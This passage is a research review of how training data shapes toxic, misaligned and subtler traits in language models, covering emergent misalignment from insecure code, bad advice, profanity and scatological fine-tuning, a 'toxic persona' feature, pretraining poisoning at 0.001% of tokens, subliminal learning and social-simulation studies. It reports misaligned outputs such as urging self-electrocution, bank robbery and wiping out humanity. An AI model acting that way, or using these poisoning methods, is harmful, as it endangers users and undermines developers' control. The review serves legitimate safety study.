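Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote a collection of hate speech and measured the effect of fine-tuning models on the rewritten text. They had one model rewrite each passage while a smaller model, trained on the original hate speech, identified words to avoid. They generated several versions of each passage and chose one for its low toxicity and similarity to the original meaning.

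They tested GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with ToxiGen prompts. Its chance of writing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 18%, while the best earlier methods they tried left it at 42%. For prompts about disability, which they had left out of the rewritten text, the chance fell from 40% to 19%. The method of rewriting mattered, since a simpler rewrite that used only the instruction lowered the 54% figure only to 48%.

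The study has three weaknesses. Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to score the models, so the models may have learned to avoid what Detoxify detects rather than what people consider toxic. They also compared the results with the untouched model rather than with a copy fine-tuned on the original hate speech. And they started with pretrained models, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of pretraining on rewritten text.

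The rewritten text also made GPT2-XL's writing more repetitive, with about half as many different three-word sequences for its length. The researchers acknowledge that their method can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and the original tone. So removing toxicity from training text could make a model worse at some subtler traits, since people often express toxicity and these traits in the same sentence.

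### Cause and ease of learning

The experiments give strong evidence that toxic text in training causes toxic output. The effect appears in both further training and training from scratch, whether researchers add toxic text or remove it, and it shrinks when they mask the loss on toxic words. But these results don't show that models reproduce toxic text more readily than other text, because next-token prediction should have the same effect with any kind of text. For example, a model trained on more recipes would write more recipes.

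The evidence on sexual content is weaker. The toxicity classifier that Longpre and colleagues used also reacts to explicit language, and documents with high toxicity scores were more than four times as sexually explicit as average. Their strictest filter must have removed a lot of sexual writing, but they didn't measure its effect on sexual output separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content out of a recent model's pretraining text, which is common practice. To isolate the effect of this filtering, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model with the sexual material left in.

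To find out whether models learn toxicity from fewer examples than other traits, researchers would have to vary another trait in the same way and test much smaller amounts of text. The smallest nonzero share of 4chan posts was 5%, or about a billion tokens, and the smallest share of toxic text in Wang and colleagues' shorter runs was 2%. If a model needed only a few thousand insults to learn to write them, neither experiment could detect that.

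*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) comes closest to such a test with something other than toxicity. The researchers added comments favouring one of two named entities to the training text, then measured how often models preferred that entity. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose from 55.3% to 58.3% when the added comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, to 64.8% at 0.01%, and to 73.9% at 0.1%.

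A model can therefore pick up a preference from very little text, even if that text isn't rude or sexual. Post-training weakened the preference. In the small model, supervised fine-tuning on example answers reduced the largest effect from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, and larger models kept less than 15% of the effect. But learning to favour one name over another is more like learning a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, than learning to be tactful, and the size of the effect can't be compared with a ToxiGen score.

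A direct test could repeat the 4chan experiment with dry humour. One set of models would have insults added to its training data and another the same number of tokens of deadpan jokes, in shares from 0.001% upwards. Judges would rate the output without knowing which set had produced it. If convincing insults appeared at 0.01% and convincing jokes only at 1%, the models would have needed a hundred times as much text to learn the jokes. The hard part would be collecting enough jokes with their context intact.

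## Fine-tuning experiments and the internal features they switch on

Fine-tuning a trained assistant on 200 harmless answers about excrement can make it occasionally encourage a user to mix household cleaning products. Fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic tastes also produces harmful answers, at about the same low rate. This suggests that crudeness in the training answers may have little to do with the harmful behaviour, although the first result alone suggests that crude behaviour is easy to bring out in a polite assistant.

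These experiments bear on easier elicitation. Because they start with finished assistants, the results also depend on how well post-training holds.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated wiping out humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves in harmful ways its developers did not intend. They call the spread from narrow training to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

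The effect differs from a simple loss of safeguards. Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which complied but did not become broadly malicious. The insecure-code model typically still refused openly harmful requests, yet it misbehaved in response to ordinary ones.

A misaligned answer need not be toxic, since a plan for fraud can be polite. Researchers found the connection between misalignment and toxicity in the models' internal features.

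### Looking for the cause inside GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect as fine-tuning on bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 other questions. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

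Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model's list began with freelance work, while the list from the model trained on bad car advice began with robbing a bank.

Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor. If openly bad content had an especially strong effect, the obviously wrong advice should have caused more. However, the grading rules excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those answers.

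To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into simpler parts. This is useful because, with superposition, no single number in the activations corresponds to one concept. The autoencoder approximates the activations for each token as a sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a feature direction and each f is that feature's strength. Training pushes the network to reproduce x accurately while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. For example, a villain's threat might have a strength of 3 for "quoted speech", 5 for "menace" and zero for every other feature.

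The team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They measured each feature's average strength on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose strength had increased the most. A feature can strengthen as a side effect, so they steered the model with each one. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than a tenth of the answers incoherent.

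### What the toxic persona feature does

The most powerful of the ten features, which the OpenAI team named the "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The passages that activated it most include a wartime transcript of German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd, a fictional schemer plotting to force a marriage, and a man boasting of a method for seducing any woman. None of these passages depends on a slur, and the feature tracks a type of character over a long stretch of text.

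A model can therefore learn abuse as a personality trait as well as a set of words. Earlier calculations suggested that crude traits have an advantage because one word can identify them. The toxic persona feature shows that GPT-4o also represents a form of nastiness that takes context to recognise.

Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. The model made more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Weakening the feature in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed the effect of training on insecure code but worked less well on a model trained to give bad legal information. Strong steering also made some answers incoherent or cut them short.

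The feature was also a sensitive warning sign. Its strength rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Three respond to it directly, in satirical bad advice, reported speech and fiction. Another three respond to descriptions of what not to do, to understatement and to scathing reviews. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate two of the direct sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the one for understatement. The same few thousand examples therefore activated features for irony as well as the one for toxicity.

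That weakens the idea that crude traits are uniquely easy to bring out, but it doesn't show that a model can be made to write good irony. The team looked only for features that control misalignment, so features for tact or warmth were unlikely to appear on the list. And a feature for satirical bad advice may have little in common with the dinner guest's remark about the burnt roast.

### Why the behaviour spreads and how quickly it reverses

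Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. When the model is fine-tuned on bad car advice, strengthening a malicious character is one way to make that advice more probable and so lower the loss. That character would also give harmful advice on other subjects, such as recommending a bank robbery.

The researchers found some support for this in o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer, with no example to copy, yet it became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona. Because a score carries so little information, the researchers think the training drew on a character already represented in the model.

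Recovery took far fewer examples. The team fine-tuned the model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. About 120 examples cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, although the paper's summary gives 200 as the number needed for full recovery. The same amount of training on correct health advice, unrelated to code, left a score of 0.5%.

Restoring good behaviour took 30 to 50 times fewer examples than the team had used to bring out bad behaviour. The ratio isn't a fair measure of how much easier good behaviour is to train, since fewer than 6,000 bad examples might have been enough and earlier post-training had already taught the model to behave well. Some kinds of misbehaviour also remained above their original level after longer retraining. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model generally tends towards its worst characters.

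### Training on profanity

Bad advice is harmful but not crude, so two independent researchers tried data that was crude but harmless. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a researcher who writes as megasilverfist had one model explain topics from Wikipedia and another rewrite the explanations with frequent swearing but the same facts. The rewriting model and a third model then rejected any answers that insulted the reader or demeaned a group, which left about 2,000 profane answers.

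Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on these answers radically changed its behaviour. An automatic judge gave very low marks to many of its answers to the questions from the insecure-code study, but when the researcher read the 75 worst, only 10 were clearly malicious and two were merely selfish. A control model trained on the clean explanations gave no malicious answers.

The judge was biased against swearing, even after the researcher told it to ignore tone. It gave 0 out of 100 to an answer that swore at a bored user, then asked what was wrong and offered to help. That answer is toxic by the usual definition, but it also has some gruff warmth. A much worse answer got the same score. It asked the user to track down a woman who had left the speaker, and described her in degrading sexual terms.

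The training data consisted of encyclopedia facts with added swearing, so it should have contained nothing like that request. The model seems to have inferred a character from the swearing. The researcher thought all 75 answers fitted a person who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones resembled ordinary human nastiness more than a cartoon villain's. In a preliminary follow-up, megasilverfist reported that the internal directions of misaligned models form distinct clusters.

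The experiment is small. One person did most of the rating, and family members checked ten of the judgments. It also provides little evidence about explicit sexual training data. The researcher had planned to start with sexual content but dropped the idea, partly because many of the models didn't reliably refuse to write it.

### Training on toilet humour

The excrement experiment used far fewer examples. For *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), Jonathan Bostock had Claude write 200 correct answers with a scatological theme. One answer, to a question about what a person might find on a pavement, was "Dog poo". A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the set. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the answers and then asked it each of eight questions 200 times.

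The fine-tuned model rarely gave harmful answers, but it did so much more often than the original model. Some of these answers were not about excrement, including one that expressed a wish to hack into government systems. Bostock later trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it produced less harmful output.

The control was an imperfect match because the scatological answers were harder for the model to predict, with a starting loss of about 6 nats against 3 for the ordinary answers. Both losses ended near 1, so the crude data changed the model's predictions about two and a half times as much. To test whether this difference alone could explain the result, a reader rewrote the answers in mystical language, for example describing manure as consciousness fertilising itself. The starting loss was even higher, at about 7, but the model became less misaligned than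 Bostock's, so the crude style probably contributed to the result.

Another commenter compared fine-tuning to a Bayesian update over characters, in which each example makes some characters more probable. If a crude character is only 5% more likely than the usual assistant to give each answer, and the answers are independent, 200 of them multiply the odds of that character by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Two hundred examples of dry wit would add up in the same way, even if each one were weak evidence. Real training isn't exact Bayesian reasoning, but this is a reason to expect crude traits to have less of an advantage in fine-tuning than in a short prompt.

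### Junk posts from X

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four assistants on posts from X (formerly Twitter) and measured the effect on their reasoning, safety and personality scores. In the main comparison, the "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while the control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set held about 1.2 million tokens. After this extra pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned every model on 5,000 ordinary instructions.

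In the personality test, the model reads descriptions of concrete situations and chooses what to do. The scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | No X posts | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism (manipulativeness) | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
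| Openness | 52.5 | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 44.3 | 54.1 |

Training on the control posts alone accounts for about half of the rise in psychopathy from 2.2 to 75.7. The score also doesn't rise steadily with the amount of junk. It was 29.4 with an even mixture of junk and control posts, lower than with control posts alone. Extraversion doubled too, so the training brought out more than dark traits.

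The researchers repeated the experiment with a second definition of junk, based on sensational or superficial content. The psychopathy score was 46.1 after training on pure junk, 25.8 after control posts, and 9.3 after a mixture that was 80% junk. Because the score did not rise steadily with the share of junk, these results are weak evidence for a lasting change of character.

The study also did not select posts for toxicity. A short, popular post could be a slur, a joke or a picture caption, and the researchers didn't separate them. Training on the junk posts also damaged the model's reasoning. Its accuracy on a set of science questions was 57.2%, compared with 72.1% after training on the control posts, mostly because it skipped steps or answered without thinking. A model that reads a situation carelessly may choose a callous action even if it has no stable tendency to be callous.

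This damage was much harder to repair than the effects of insecure code. Even after 50,000 instruction examples, the model remained 17.4 percentage points worse than the original on a test of whether it follows harmful instructions. Part of the difference may be that Xing and colleagues used further pretraining, while the OpenAI team used a short round of fine-tuning.

### Harmless data with similar effects

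Harmless data can cause misalignment even when it isn't crude. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets from earlier experiments, Bostock's scatological answers and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences. The aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.88% of the time and the scatological answers 4.52% of the time.

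Unusual taste had about as much effect as toilet humour. The difference between the two rates is too small to mean much, because when the team rescored identical answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the measured rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%.

The comparison is inconclusive because the sets differ in size. Domingues and colleagues list about 5,000 examples in the aesthetic set and 200 in the scatological one. If Gupta and colleagues used both in full, the crude answers had nearly the same effect with a twenty-fifth of the examples. Testing whether crude data is more potent would require equal numbers of examples and training steps for both sets.

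Part of the cause may be that the training answers are unusual. A commenter on Bostock's post noted that popular aesthetic preferences had not caused misalignment, and suggested that models may store "normal" and "well-behaved" in overlapping directions. If so, training a model to be odd would also make it slightly less well behaved. On this account, crude answers have an effect because assistants rarely give them.

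Even training on good answers can cause misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models trained on behaviour that was right in one setting but wrong in another. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions about gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. These increases are far larger than those from toilet humour, although the tests were different.

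*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) evaluated more than a million answers and found that a model could keep both its new skill and its good behaviour if fine-tuning stopped early. A result that appears only after excessive training is poor evidence that a trait was easy to bring out.

### Abuse compared with other kinds of misbehaviour

Most of these studies report a single rate of misalignment, which can't show whether abuse appears more readily than other faults. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples, such as wrong advice, insecure code and flattery, and tested them on 3,202 prompts. They excluded prompts on the same subject as the training data. They required at least 4,000 examples per set, so Bostock's was too small.

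They scored each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model wrote abuse in response to 10% of prompts before fine-tuning and 28% afterwards, the shift would be 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 0.2. The table gives the simple average of the published shifts for the eight models.

| Behaviour | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 |
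| Making up facts | 0.27 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 |
| Hostility to humans or human oversight | 0.23 |
| Abusive and toxic content | 0.21 |
| Other dangerous content | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy | 0.14 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.05 |

Abuse ranked fifth, and deception, which is usually less obvious than an insult, had the largest shift in nine of the 13 training sets. This counts against the view that crude behaviour emerges first when training goes wrong.

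But the formula exaggerates changes in behaviour that was already common. The models gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before any fine-tuning, because the prompts put them under pressure to lie. Starting from 60%, a shift of 0.43 is a rise of 17 percentage points. If a model almost never wrote abuse, a shift of 0.21 would be a rise of about 21 points, so abuse could rank above deception if the ranking counted extra bad answers.

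The team also tested whether the models had simply become less capable. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift in abuse, 0.64, and lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much ability, 5.9 points, but its shift in abuse was only 0.16, so loss of ability can't be the whole explanation. Control models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no change.

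One recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any of the eight measures. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method affected only part of its unusual design. They trained each combination of model and data only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The abuse prompts asked for insults or presented toxic statements for the model to endorse, so they measured its willingness to go along with abuse more than its spontaneous rudeness. None of the training sets was designed to bring out tact or humour, and none of the tests measured either.

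### Preferences hidden in numbers

A harmless trait can pass from one model to another through data that doesn't mention it, which Cloud and colleagues named "subliminal learning" in 2025. In their experiments, a "teacher" model with a preference, such as a favourite animal, wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers picked up the preference. *Mechanist* (2026) gives an example prompt, which asks the teacher to extend the list "693, 738, 556".

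*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the result with Qwen2.5-7B. The effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes were slightly larger than in the original study. The preference probably transfers because a student that starts with the same parameters as its teacher moves towards the teacher's parameters as it learns to copy any of the teacher's output.

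A shared starting point helps to explain the effect but may not be necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between models with different starting parameters, training text and even designs. In models that process images as well as text, *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the strength of the transfer depended on the animal, the model and how the teacher generated its numbers.

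These results show that fine-tuning can pass a trait to a model without distinctive words, or any words at all. A liking for pandas is neither crude nor visible in a list of numbers, so a toxicity filter would find nothing to remove from such data. Still, a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than dry humour, since a single word is enough to express it. The experiments don't show that fine-tuning can transmit a personality this way.

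### Whether post-training removes toxicity

A small amount of fine-tuning may bring out crude behaviour because post-training never removed it. Lee and colleagues found evidence for this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained GPT-2 to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones and compared its internals before and after. The parts that promoted toxic words had hardly changed. The model had learned to keep its activations out of the range that triggered them, and a small internal change was enough to make it toxic again.

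GPT-2 is an old, small model, but the behaviour of later models is consistent with the GPT-2 results. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct seldom wrote toxic text after innocuous prompts, but it did so after more than half of the toxic ones. The assistants in the profanity experiment wouldn't swear even when asked to imitate a sailor, but they swore fluently when told to directly.

But in OpenAI's experiments, the absence of safety training did not by itself reveal a toxic persona. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it had a misalignment score of 7% because of a few narrow failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly malicious. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so safety training had given the ordinary version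 little protection against becoming misaligned.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that a model needs to write harmful answers once its refusals have failed. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to such answers, excluded those important for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining top contributors to zero. Zeroing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers. Most other abilities remained largely intact, although the models refused more harmless requests.

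The parameters involved in very different kinds of harmful output overlapped. When the team removed those involved in writing malicious software, the models also produced less hate speech, fewer instructions for physical harm and less adult content. The parameters for harmful output barely overlapped with those for answering trivia questions.

The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. Further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to produce harmful answers, which suggests that the underlying knowledge remained. In the emergent misalignment experiments, removing a similar set of parameters before fine-tuning made bad behaviour less likely to spread beyond the training subject.

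Post-training helped to create this separate mechanism. In base models, harmful and ordinary abilities were harder to separate. Across saved copies of Olmo 3, the separation became clearer as post-training progressed, especially after the stage that trains on better and worse answers. Post-training therefore reorganises how the model produces toxic behaviour, as well as hiding it.

Malicious software and adult content share parameters even though the texts have little in common, possibly because developers train assistants to refuse both. For the same reason, a request for a consensual love scene might depend on some of the same parameters as a request for abuse.

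Good tendencies from pretraining can survive post-training too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. They then had the models choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, but did not measure toxicity. When stories of well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training text, the base model's misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After the same post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added stories still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

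Another model in the study was trained on extra stories about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it made misaligned choices 51% of the time, slightly more often than the model without added stories. After post-training, it made them less often than that model. Similarly, the model trained on some 4chan posts was easier to detoxify than the one trained on clean text alone.

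## Direct comparisons between toxicity and subtler human traits

In direct comparisons, models' writing is usually less toxic than people's, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts for ordinary output. It also tends to lack sarcasm and humour. Researchers can easily push a model into rudeness, and about as easily into exaggeration, flattery and playfulness. These studies all tested finished models, so they can't show which traits a model learns first.

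### Telling models from social media users

The Computational Turing Test, in which models imitate real social media users, is the largest of these comparisons. Pagan and colleagues tested nine open models from six families. The models imitated the 250 people on Twitter (now X), 492 members of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. They worked from GPT-4o's description of each user's interests and style.

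The classifier that the team trained to spot the models' replies was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. It most often failed to spot replies from the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than much smaller models.

The researchers tried several ways of making the replies more convincing. The description of the user made almost no difference. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding the user's earlier posts on related subjects lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning helped some models but made others easier to detect. Finally, the researchers had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human. After these changes, the first classifier still identified the models'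 replies with 70% to 80% accuracy.

To find out which features distinguished the models' text from human text, the team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on measurements such as word count, punctuation, emojis, sentiment and toxicity. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three platforms. On X and Reddit it became more important after the improvements to the prompts, which made the models' use of hashtags and emojis on X more lifelike but improved their emotional tone less.

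The random forest's inputs included no measure of irony, tact or dry humour. Toxicity ranked high only among the features the researchers measured, so the ranking can't show whether models imitate toxicity better or worse than those traits.

### Too little toxicity or too much

A clue's importance doesn't indicate which group scores higher on it. If people's replies had an average toxicity score of 0.20 and the models' had 0.05, the forest could use the difference to separate them, and it could do so just as well if the scores were reversed.

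Other accounts of the research report that the models were less toxic than people. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the project, cites an earlier version of the research for the finding that language models use "considerably less toxic language than humans". The news report *Researchers surprised that with AI, toxicity is harder to fake than intelligence* (2025) describes an overly friendly tone as the most persistent giveaway. In a passage that the education commentator Stephen Downes quotes, it adds that the models' toxicity scores were consistently lower than people's on all three platforms.

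These models therefore wrote less toxic text than the people they were imitating, even with those people's own posts in the prompt. Part of the gap may reflect less swearing rather than less hostility, because the team scored toxicity with a version of Detoxify, which is sensitive to profanity.

Post-training probably explains some of the shortfall too. Bouleimen and colleagues say that the difference applies especially to models trained as assistants, and the base models in the Computational Turing Test passed more often than the assistants. These results are consistent with base models writing about as toxically as their training text and post-training reducing that toxicity in assistants.

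### What human readers notice

Bouleimen and colleagues gave a similar task to people instead of a classifier. They took real Reddit discussions about everyday subjects such as food, health and relationships, and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite every comment. The rewritten discussions kept the same structure and roughly the same number of words per comment. The prompt told the models to behave like Reddit users but didn't assign them personalities. Participants saw the real and rewritten discussions side by side and chose the one they thought people had written.

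The 203 participants who passed the attention checks were right 61% of the time. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%). Guessing would give 50%, so these figures overstate how often readers really saw a difference. If a reader recognises the human discussion with probability k and otherwise guesses, the expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

An accuracy of 56% then gives k = 0.12, and 66% gives k = 0.32. Under this simple model, readers spotted Llama's imitation about one time in eight and otherwise guessed.

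The researchers then looked at how the 58 most successful participants had recognised the artificial discussions. Some had noticed a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and others a lack of profanity or other emotional language. Participants also mentioned stiff formality, excessive agreement and a lack of genuine opinions or personal stories.

The paper gives two figures for a lack of sarcasm and humour, 49.1% of comments in the text and 12.3% in the table. The text seems to have taken some of its figures from the wrong rows. If the table is correct, about seven participants mentioned a lack of humour and about seven mentioned a lack of profanity or emotion, so these few readers noticed the absence of the crude trait about as often as the absence of the subtle one.

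*Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) also compares the two kinds of trait, using replies that argue against harmful comments (counterspeech). The models' replies were less toxic than people's, but the models had difficulty using humour and sarcasm and seldom answered a comment with a question. Their replies averaged about 46 words, compared with 19 for people's. Even so, 77% of evaluators said the model's reply would persuade them more easily than the person's if they had written the harmful comment. The task favours restraint, so the result may not apply to casual conversation.

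In both studies, the models produced less of both the crude trait and the subtle one than people do. Neither study measured the two shortfalls on a common scale, so models could still come closer to people's rate of insults than to their rate of jokes.

A good prompt can reduce the gap in social behaviour. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a test in which judges held live chats with a person and a machine and decided which was which. When the models were told to adopt a particular persona, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and a large Llama model 56% of the time. These rates dropped sharply without the persona. This is evidence that a short instruction can bring out social behaviour other than insults, although a convincing chat may depend on casual spelling and slang as much as on warmth or wit.

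### Passing as a person and passing as a particular person

In the Computational Turing Test, by contrast, giving the models a description of the user barely helped. The San Diego models only had to seem like a person, while the models in this test had to match real users' style closely enough to fool a trained classifier.

Pagan and colleagues also measured how closely a model's reply matched the meaning of the user's real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On X, the median for an ordinary reply was 0.19. Choosing the most human-sounding of 20 replies lowered the median to 0.17, while choosing the one closest in meaning to the real reply raised it to 0.32. The most human-sounding reply was also the closest in meaning only 5% to 10% of the time, little more than the 5% expected by chance.

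A subtler trait such as a stable personality involves what someone would say as well as how they would say it. A reply that imitates a user's missing capital letters but expresses the wrong opinion is only a surface imitation. The same applies to toxicity. A model that swears as often as a certain user, but at friends instead of opponents, has copied only that user's vocabulary.

### Personality in Reddit comments

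In *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025) compared the personalities that models and people seem to have in their writing. They collected open-ended questions from 175 Reddit communities and had six models answer "like several social media users". An automatic classifier scored the comments on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (worry and negative emotion).

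| Writer | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.309 | 0.512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.330 | 0.518 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.354 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.376 | 0.483 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.395 | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.400 | 0.476 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.416 | 0.450 |

All six models scored as more agreeable than people. The standard deviation of agreeableness across individual Reddit comments was 0.066, so Llama's average was about 1.6 standard deviations above the human average and Claude's was only about 0.3 above. Five of the models also scored lower than people for neuroticism. Claude Sonnet 4 scored very slightly higher, although the paper's summary describes the models as lower in general. Extraversion was almost the same in people and models.

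So the models overproduced a pleasant trait, but the classifier measures wording, not whether the warmth suits the occasion. Many of the models' comments opened with stock phrases like "Hey, I totally get where you're coming from!" ChatGPT's reply to "I hate Beth!" used the same all-purpose sympathy, which a tactful person would use less often. A model can therefore produce too many agreeable phrases and still show too little tact.

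The models also told personal stories, whose absence readers had noticed in the Collective Turing Test. When a Reddit user with post-traumatic stress described losing memories, Claude began its comment with a cheerful obscenity and then invented a similar problem of its own. Llama, replying to the same post, made up a car accident. The prompts probably explain the difference between the studies, since Sotto Porat and Rabinovich asked for several comments by different people at once. Claude's obscenity was friendly, but a classifier that relied on swearwords might have counted it as toxic.

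The prompt asked for variety, and the models wrote each comment as a different imaginary person, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can keep up one personality. This setup may be why the models' agreeableness scores varied slightly more than people's did.

### When imitation goes too far

Some simulations do produce too much toxicity. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to the same posts as the real user. In one version, it received only the user's political leaning, and in the other it received the user's nickname, profile and some past posts.

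The extra information made the replies more consistent with the user's politics but also more toxic and more hostile towards the other party. When the model DeepSeek imitated Republicans, the share of its replies that matched their politics rose from about 45% to 95%. But when it imitated politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The models made moderates sound partisan and exaggerated how partisans sound, more so on the right than on the left.

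The models amplified the toxicity of the people they imitated, which is the best evidence in these comparisons that language models readily reproduce toxic content. But the models also overused partisan hashtags, emojis and emotional phrases. Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration", meaning that models exaggerate a person's most noticeable traits, including toxicity. Models might also exaggerate the compliments of a user known for gushing, though the study didn't test that.

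The exaggeration also affected vocabulary. Over a few posts, the models used a wider range of words than real users, but over many posts they became more repetitive. Short tests will therefore tend to overrate how well a model imitates an individual's style.

It isn't clear why these models overshot when those in the Computational Turing Test fell short, even though both sets of models had seen users' past posts. The studies used different models, and Nudo and colleagues chose only posts about a bitter election. But Reddit's politics forum is also heated, so the subject alone can't explain the difference.

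Toxicity can also be too high in one place and too low in another. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit.

| Average toxicity score | Real forum | Simulated forum |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.031 | 0.116 |
| Comments | 0.189 | 0.161 |
| All messages | 0.119 | 0.143 |

The model produced roughly the right amount of toxicity overall, about 20% more than the real users, but too much of it was in opening posts and too little in comments. On the real forum, people typically posted a link politely and then insulted each other underneath it, so comments were about six times as toxic as posts. In the simulation, comments were only 1.4 times as toxic as posts.

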